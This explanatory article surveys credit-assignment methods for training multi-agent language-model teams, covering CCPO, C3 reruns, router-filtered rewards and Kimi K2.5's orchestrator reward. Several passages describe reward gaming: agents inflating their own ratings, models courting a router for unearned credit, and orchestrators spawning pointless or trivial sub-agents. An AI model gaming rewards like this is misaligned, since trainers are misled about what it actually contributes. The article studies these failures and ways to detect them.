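*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* compares the team's score with the score when one agent is missing, which makes its method, CCPO, a form of difference reward. The team consists of a Thinker, which writes out some reasoning, and a Solver, which reads it and answers. The Thinker's credit is the team's score minus the Solver's score when it answers alone. The Solver's credit can't be calculated the same way, because the team gives no answer without it. Its reward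 instead combines the team's score with the Solver's score when it works alone.

With GRPO, CCPO did slightly better than a shared score on MATH500 for all four models tested:

| Model | Shared score | CCPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 60.0% | 61.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 51.8% | 53.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 75.4% | 77.6% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 78.0% | 79.4% |

The largest of these gains is 11 questions out of 500. On AMC23, a smaller set of competition problems, CCPO raised the smallest model's score from 20 to 35 per cent but lowered that of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 57.5 to 45 per cent. CCPO also needs extra runs in which the Solver works alone, and the shared-score teams in the comparison did not get the same amount of computation. Small but consistent gains on the first test and large changes in both directions on AMC23 are weak evidence that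 the method helps in general.

The same paper tests a method that needs less computation, in which the Thinker and Solver rate themselves and each other. The ratings move each agent's reward slightly up or down from a base of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. An agent with a higher rating gets more of the credit for a success and more of the blame for a failure. If training also adjusts how agents write their ratings, agents on a team that is usually right have an incentive to rate themselves highly, because they will receive credit more often than blame. Results under another training method, GSPO, were mixed and give no clear reason to prefer these ratings to a shared score.

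### Rerunning from a fixed point

A team that works entirely in text has an advantage over a team of robots, because a trainer can replace any message in the transcript and let the team continue from there. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses this to calculate credit with a method called C3. An agent writes several alternative messages at the same point, and C3 runs the team to the end from each one, several times if compute allows. It then compares each message's average score with the average for the other alternatives.

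Suppose a planner writes two plans, and the solver answers four times after each. Plan A leads to three correct answers and plan B to one. The table compares the credit C3 assigns with the credit the same eight attempts would receive from a shared score under GRPO.

| Message | Shared score | C3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | +1 three times, −1 once | +0.5 |
| Plan B | +1 once, −1 three times | −0.5 |
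| Correct answer after plan A | +1 | +0.33 |
| Wrong answer after plan A | −1 | −1 |
| Correct answer after plan B | +1 | +1 |
| Wrong answer after plan B | −1 | −0.33 |

Under C3, the solver gets more credit for success and less blame for failure when the plan is bad than when it is good. The shared score doesn't make this distinction.

Chen and colleagues checked the credit against more extensive reruns before using it for training. On a team of two agents, C3's ranking of the alternatives, based on four runs per message, had a correlation of 0.69 with a reference based on 16 fresh runs. Two such references had a correlation of only 0.73 with each other, so C3's score was close to the highest it could have reached. A critic trained on the same runs reached 0.29. In Moghaddasi's firefighting experiments, replayed credit also clearly outperformed learned credit.

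They then trained two-agent teams with C3 and with MAGRPO, which gives every message in an attempt the same score. Averaged over five training runs, C3 scored 82.8 per cent on MATH500 and MAGRPO scored 74.5. Both scored 93.4 per cent on GSM8K, a set of easier arithmetic word problems. These runs limited each message to 512 tokens (short pieces of text), so part of the gain on harder problems may have come from learning to finish within the limit. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, C3 gained an average of 2.3 percentage points over the untrained team across four tests, and a third method, which uses a critic, gained 1.2.

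C3 also took less computation than its many reruns might suggest. Eight separate attempts by two agents produce 16 messages, but two plans with four answers each produce ten, because the answers share plans. In the runs with the longer limit, C3 used 37 per cent fewer training tokens than the critic-based method.

### The value of presence and the value of a message

CCPO and C3 estimate different things. Chen and colleagues distinguish the value of an agent's presence, measured by removing the agent, from the value of the particular message it wrote. Suppose a solver succeeds 50 per cent of the time with an empty message from the planner, 70 per cent with a vague plan and 90 per cent with a clear one. If the planner writes vague and clear plans equally often, the solver succeeds 80 per cent of the time on average.

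| Plan | Compared with an empty message | Compared with the planner's average plan |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| Clear | +0.4 | +0.1 |

The middle column helps a designer decide whether the team needs a planner. The last column shows which plans the planner should write more often.

The gap between the columns is the same for both plans, so, like the choice of default in a difference reward, it affects the noise in the planner's updates but not what the planner should learn. Chen and colleagues call the gap a bias because it stays at 0.3 however many runs the trainer adds, but that word is too strong for its effect on training.

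The gap matters to a designer who compares credit between agents. A solver trained to expect a plan may do badly with an empty message, even though it would have done well if it had never learned to rely on plans. This makes a mediocre planner look valuable. CCPO avoids part of this problem by asking the solver the original question directly instead of giving it a blank plan.

### Where reruns stop working

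The noise in C3's credit depends on how many runs a message gets and how much their results vary, not on how many agents the team has. But in a longer chain, the differences between messages may be smaller and so harder to measure. Chen and colleagues split the runs for each group of opening messages in half and checked whether both halves ranked the messages in the same order. With four runs per message, the correlation between the halves was 0.64 for a chain of two agents, 0.15 for five and 0.01 for ten.

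In the ten-agent chain, the choice of opening message made almost no difference to the final score. The variance due to real differences between messages was 0.003, compared with 0.077 in the two-agent chain, and the noise was roughly twice as large. By the paper's formula, ranking the ten-agent chain's opening messages as reliably as the two-agent chain's would take roughly 50 times as many runs. A trainer might reasonably decide that such a small difference isn't worth measuring.

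Reruns also depend on the transcript recording everything that affects what happens next. This holds for these mathematics teams, whose agents read only text, but it wouldn't hold for a team that books flights, because going back to an earlier message can't bring back a seat that somebody has since bought.

More data may not help when the logs omit something relevant. In a survey of credit assignment, Zhang describes a case where a hidden coin toss decides whether an agent takes action A or action B, and the team succeeds every time. The logs fit a world where A always works and B would work only half the time as well as they fit the reverse, so it's impossible to tell from them even whether choosing A instead of B helps or hurts.

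Few methods so far credit individual messages. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, tagged 84 works collected up to May 2026 and found only one, C3, that explicitly estimates what would have happened with a different message. Most of the works that assign credit give it to whole agents or roles.

### When a router picks one answer

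In some teams, several models answer the same question separately, and a program called a router picks one answer to send out. Only that answer receives a score. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) compares ways for the models to learn from that score.

Like any team reward, a score given to every model is noisy but unbiased, meaning that the average update is correct. The router's choice adds to the noise. Rewarding only the selected model is biased, and the paper proves that the bias comes from the reward its competitors lose when it is selected.

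In the paper's example, a router picks model 1's answer 80 per cent of the time and model 2's the rest of the time. Model 1's contribution is the team's average score minus the average score it would get by always using model 2.

| Correct answers | Team's average score | Average pay to model 1 if only the selected model is paid | Model 1's contribution | Score taken from model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
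| Both | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Model 1 only | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Model 2 only | 0.2 | 0 | −0.8 | 0.8 |

In every row, model 1's reward equals its contribution plus the score it takes from model 2. When both are correct, model 1 contributes nothing but still receives 0.8.

Being selected by the router has the same effect as being inside the payment radius. A model that makes its answers more attractive to the router earns more credit, even when another model would have answered correctly. Like the bystander at the busy site, it receives excess credit for successes that would have happened without it. If the router ignores what the models write, a model can't affect its chance of selection, and the bias disappears.

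A contribution signal works like a difference reward. It subtracts an estimate of what the other models would have scored without the model being trained. Like COMA's baseline, this subtraction doesn't change the average update, so Ben-Gal and Tong conclude that the signal can improve on a shared score only by reducing noise.

Whether crediting individual contributions is less noisy than using a shared score depends on how the trainer estimates the missing scores. The trainer sees a score only for the selected answer, so one of the paper's estimates gives extra weight to answers the router rarely picks. After training, the router strongly preferred some answers, and these weights became very large. The estimate was then 15.4 times as noisy as the shared score. Exact contributions, which the researchers calculated by grading every answer, were about half as noisy as the shared score.

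### The nine-agent experiment

A contribution signal should have a greater advantage over a shared score in larger teams, because a shared score also varies with the luck of every teammate. For one of the roles Ben-Gal and Tong tested, the noise of their signal relative to a shared score before training was 0.41 with three agents, 0.15 with six and 0.09 with nine. With three agents, the difference was too small to help. Over seven training runs, accuracy on GSM8K rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points with the shared score and by 3.3 and 3.4 with two contribution signals, but these differences were not statistically significant.

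The nine-agent test compared training signals within each team so that differences in luck between teams would cancel out. Each team had three untrained agents in one role and three identical copies in each of two other roles. The three copies in a role answered the same questions and received the same scores, but one learned from a shared score, one from a reward given only to the selected agent, and one from a contribution signal. The router selected agents at random. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over five teams at each learning rate, which sets the size of each update.

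| Learning rate | Shared score | Selected agent only | Contribution signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | +0.3 | +2.1 | +4.6 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁵ | +2.8 | +6.5 | +4.9 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | −11.7 | +2.4 | +8.3 |

The copy with the contribution signal beat the copy with the shared score in 24 of 30 comparisons, far more than chance would explain. At the highest rate in the table, four of the ten shared-score copies collapsed, ending more than 5 points below where they started, while none of the contribution-signal copies did. At two and four times that rate, most copies collapsed under every rule.

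This experiment tests the effect of noise, not incentives. The router was random, so no agent could influence its selection. All three rules therefore had the same average update, which removed the bias that is the main fault of rewarding only the selected agent. The contribution signal beat that rule in 21 of 30 comparisons, which could still be chance. The paper's evidence that the bias itself does harm comes from eight small simulated teams, whose updates the researchers calculated exactly. Rewarding only the selected agent ended below the shared score in all eight.

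### Rewards for starting sub-agents

In some systems, one model, the orchestrator, decides how many others to use. It divides a job into parts and starts a sub-agent for each. Kimi K2.5, a model from Moonshot, can direct up to 100 sub-agents, which together can make up to 1,500 tool calls, such as web searches. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the model's technical report, describes training only the orchestrator and keeping the sub-agents' parameters fixed.

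The sub-agents were frozen partly to avoid the credit problem, since whether the final answer is correct doesn't show which sub-agents worked well. Frozen sub-agents also can't learn to free-ride, because rewards don't change their behavior, but for the same reason they can't learn to work better as a team.

The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

r = λ₁ × (reward for starting sub-agents) + λ₂ × (share of sub-agents that finish) + (quality of the result)

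The developers added the reward for starting sub-agents because the orchestrator otherwise tended to do everything alone, which they call serial collapse. This reward is for presence alone, since it doesn't depend on whether the extra sub-agents help. The orchestrator could earn it by starting many sub-agents without dividing the job usefully, which *Kimi K2.5* calls spurious parallelism. The reward for finished subtasks is meant to prevent this.

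That guard is incomplete, since an orchestrator could hand out trivial subtasks that are sure to finish. The developers protected against this more reliably by gradually reducing λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training. By the end, the reward depended only on the quality of the result, so creating pointless sub-agents no longer earned any reward. A designer who uses proximity credit to get agents to gather at first could phase it out the same way.

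The developers also limited time by counting critical steps, which favours useful division of work. For each stage of the job, these are the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest sub-agent. For a job that takes 30 searches, if the orchestrator spends one step starting three sub-agents that do ten searches each, the stage takes 11 critical steps. With six sub-agents doing five searches each, it takes six. Kimi explains in its announcement of the model that extra subtasks help under this measure only if they shorten the longest path.

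This measure removes the reward for pointless sub-agents, but it doesn't penalize them. If a fourth sub-agent repeats the first one's ten searches, the stage still takes 11 critical steps, while the total number of searches rises from 30 to 40. A trainer who wants to limit total work would need a separate penalty for it, which could partly bring back the tendency not to start sub-agents at all.

*Kimi K2.5* reports that the swarm finished broad web searches up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent and raised one measure of accuracy from 72.8 to 79.0 per cent. These results support using sub-agents for such searches, but they don't isolate the effect of any one part of the reward.

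Running more sub-agents at once doesn't reliably save more time. In *SwarmBench* (2026), a test of models as orchestrators, Kimi K2.5 ran the most sub-agents at once on average, but Gemini 3 Flash, which ran a moderate number, had the largest time saving by the test's measure.

Deciding when to stop is as important as deciding how many agents to start, especially when a rule rewards agents for taking part. Zhang found that none of the 84 works explicitly trains this decision with reinforcement learning.

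### Checks a trainer can run

A trainer can test whether agents are contributing or only collecting credit. Researchers have already tried some of these checks on language models:

| Check | What it can show | Tested on language-model teams? |
|---|---|---|
| Remove an agent | Whether the team needs it | Yes, for the Thinker in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* |
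| Mask a message | Whether the next step depends on it | Yes, by Zhang and colleagues |
| Replace a message and rerun | Whether another message would have been better | Yes, by Chen and colleagues |
| Replace an agent with an idle copy | Whether the rule pays for presence | Partly, with empty messages |
| Measure duplicated work | Whether agents crowd onto the same subtask | Not directly |

The simplest way to check whether an agent contributes is to remove it. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* reports that in some pairings the Solver did better alone than with the Thinker. If removing an agent makes no difference, the trainer should also try removing it together with any agent that does similar work, since each may make up for the other's absence.

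The check needs many questions. If a team succeeds 80 per cent of the time, the two-standard-error test used earlier needs about 500 runs with the agent and 500 without it to detect a drop of 5 percentage points, and about 3,200 of each to detect a drop of 2 points. Zhang also recommends repeating runs that should be identical, to measure how much the results vary.

An idle copy posts wherever the agent would have posted but adds nothing, perhaps by restating the question. Replacing the agent with an idle copy, rather than removing it, keeps the transcript in its usual form, with no gap for later agents to work around. The trainer should record both the team's score and the reward that the idle copy would have received. Suppose the team scores 0.80 with the working agent and 0.74 with either an idle copy or nobody in its place. Under a shared score, the idle copy would receive 0.74, more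 than nine-tenths of the working agent's reward.

This is a problem only if the agent can choose which team to join. If it has to take part, working still raises its reward by 0.06. But an agent that can choose could earn 0.74 by idling here, so it has no reason to join another team where its work would raise the chance of success from 0 to 0.5.

In the closest published test, Chen and colleagues replaced one agent's message with an empty one on 150 questions in a three-agent team. They used the test to study how removing a message distorts estimates of credit. To test a reward rule, a trainer would also have to calculate the reward the idle agent would receive.

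A trainer could measure duplicated work by counting how many searches, files or calculations repeat something a teammate has already done. The time saving that *SwarmBench* reports can't detect duplication, because it is the time all the work would have taken in sequence divided by the time it actually took. If two sub-agents each spend ten minutes on the same job, this measure shows a twofold gain, even though one of them alone would have finished just as soon.

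Some duplication is useful, however. Ben-Gal and Tong judge whether an answer is correct partly by the share of other answers that agree with it, which works only if several agents attempt the same question. A trainer who finds a lot of overlap should therefore remove one of the duplicates and measure the team's result again before penalizing repetition.
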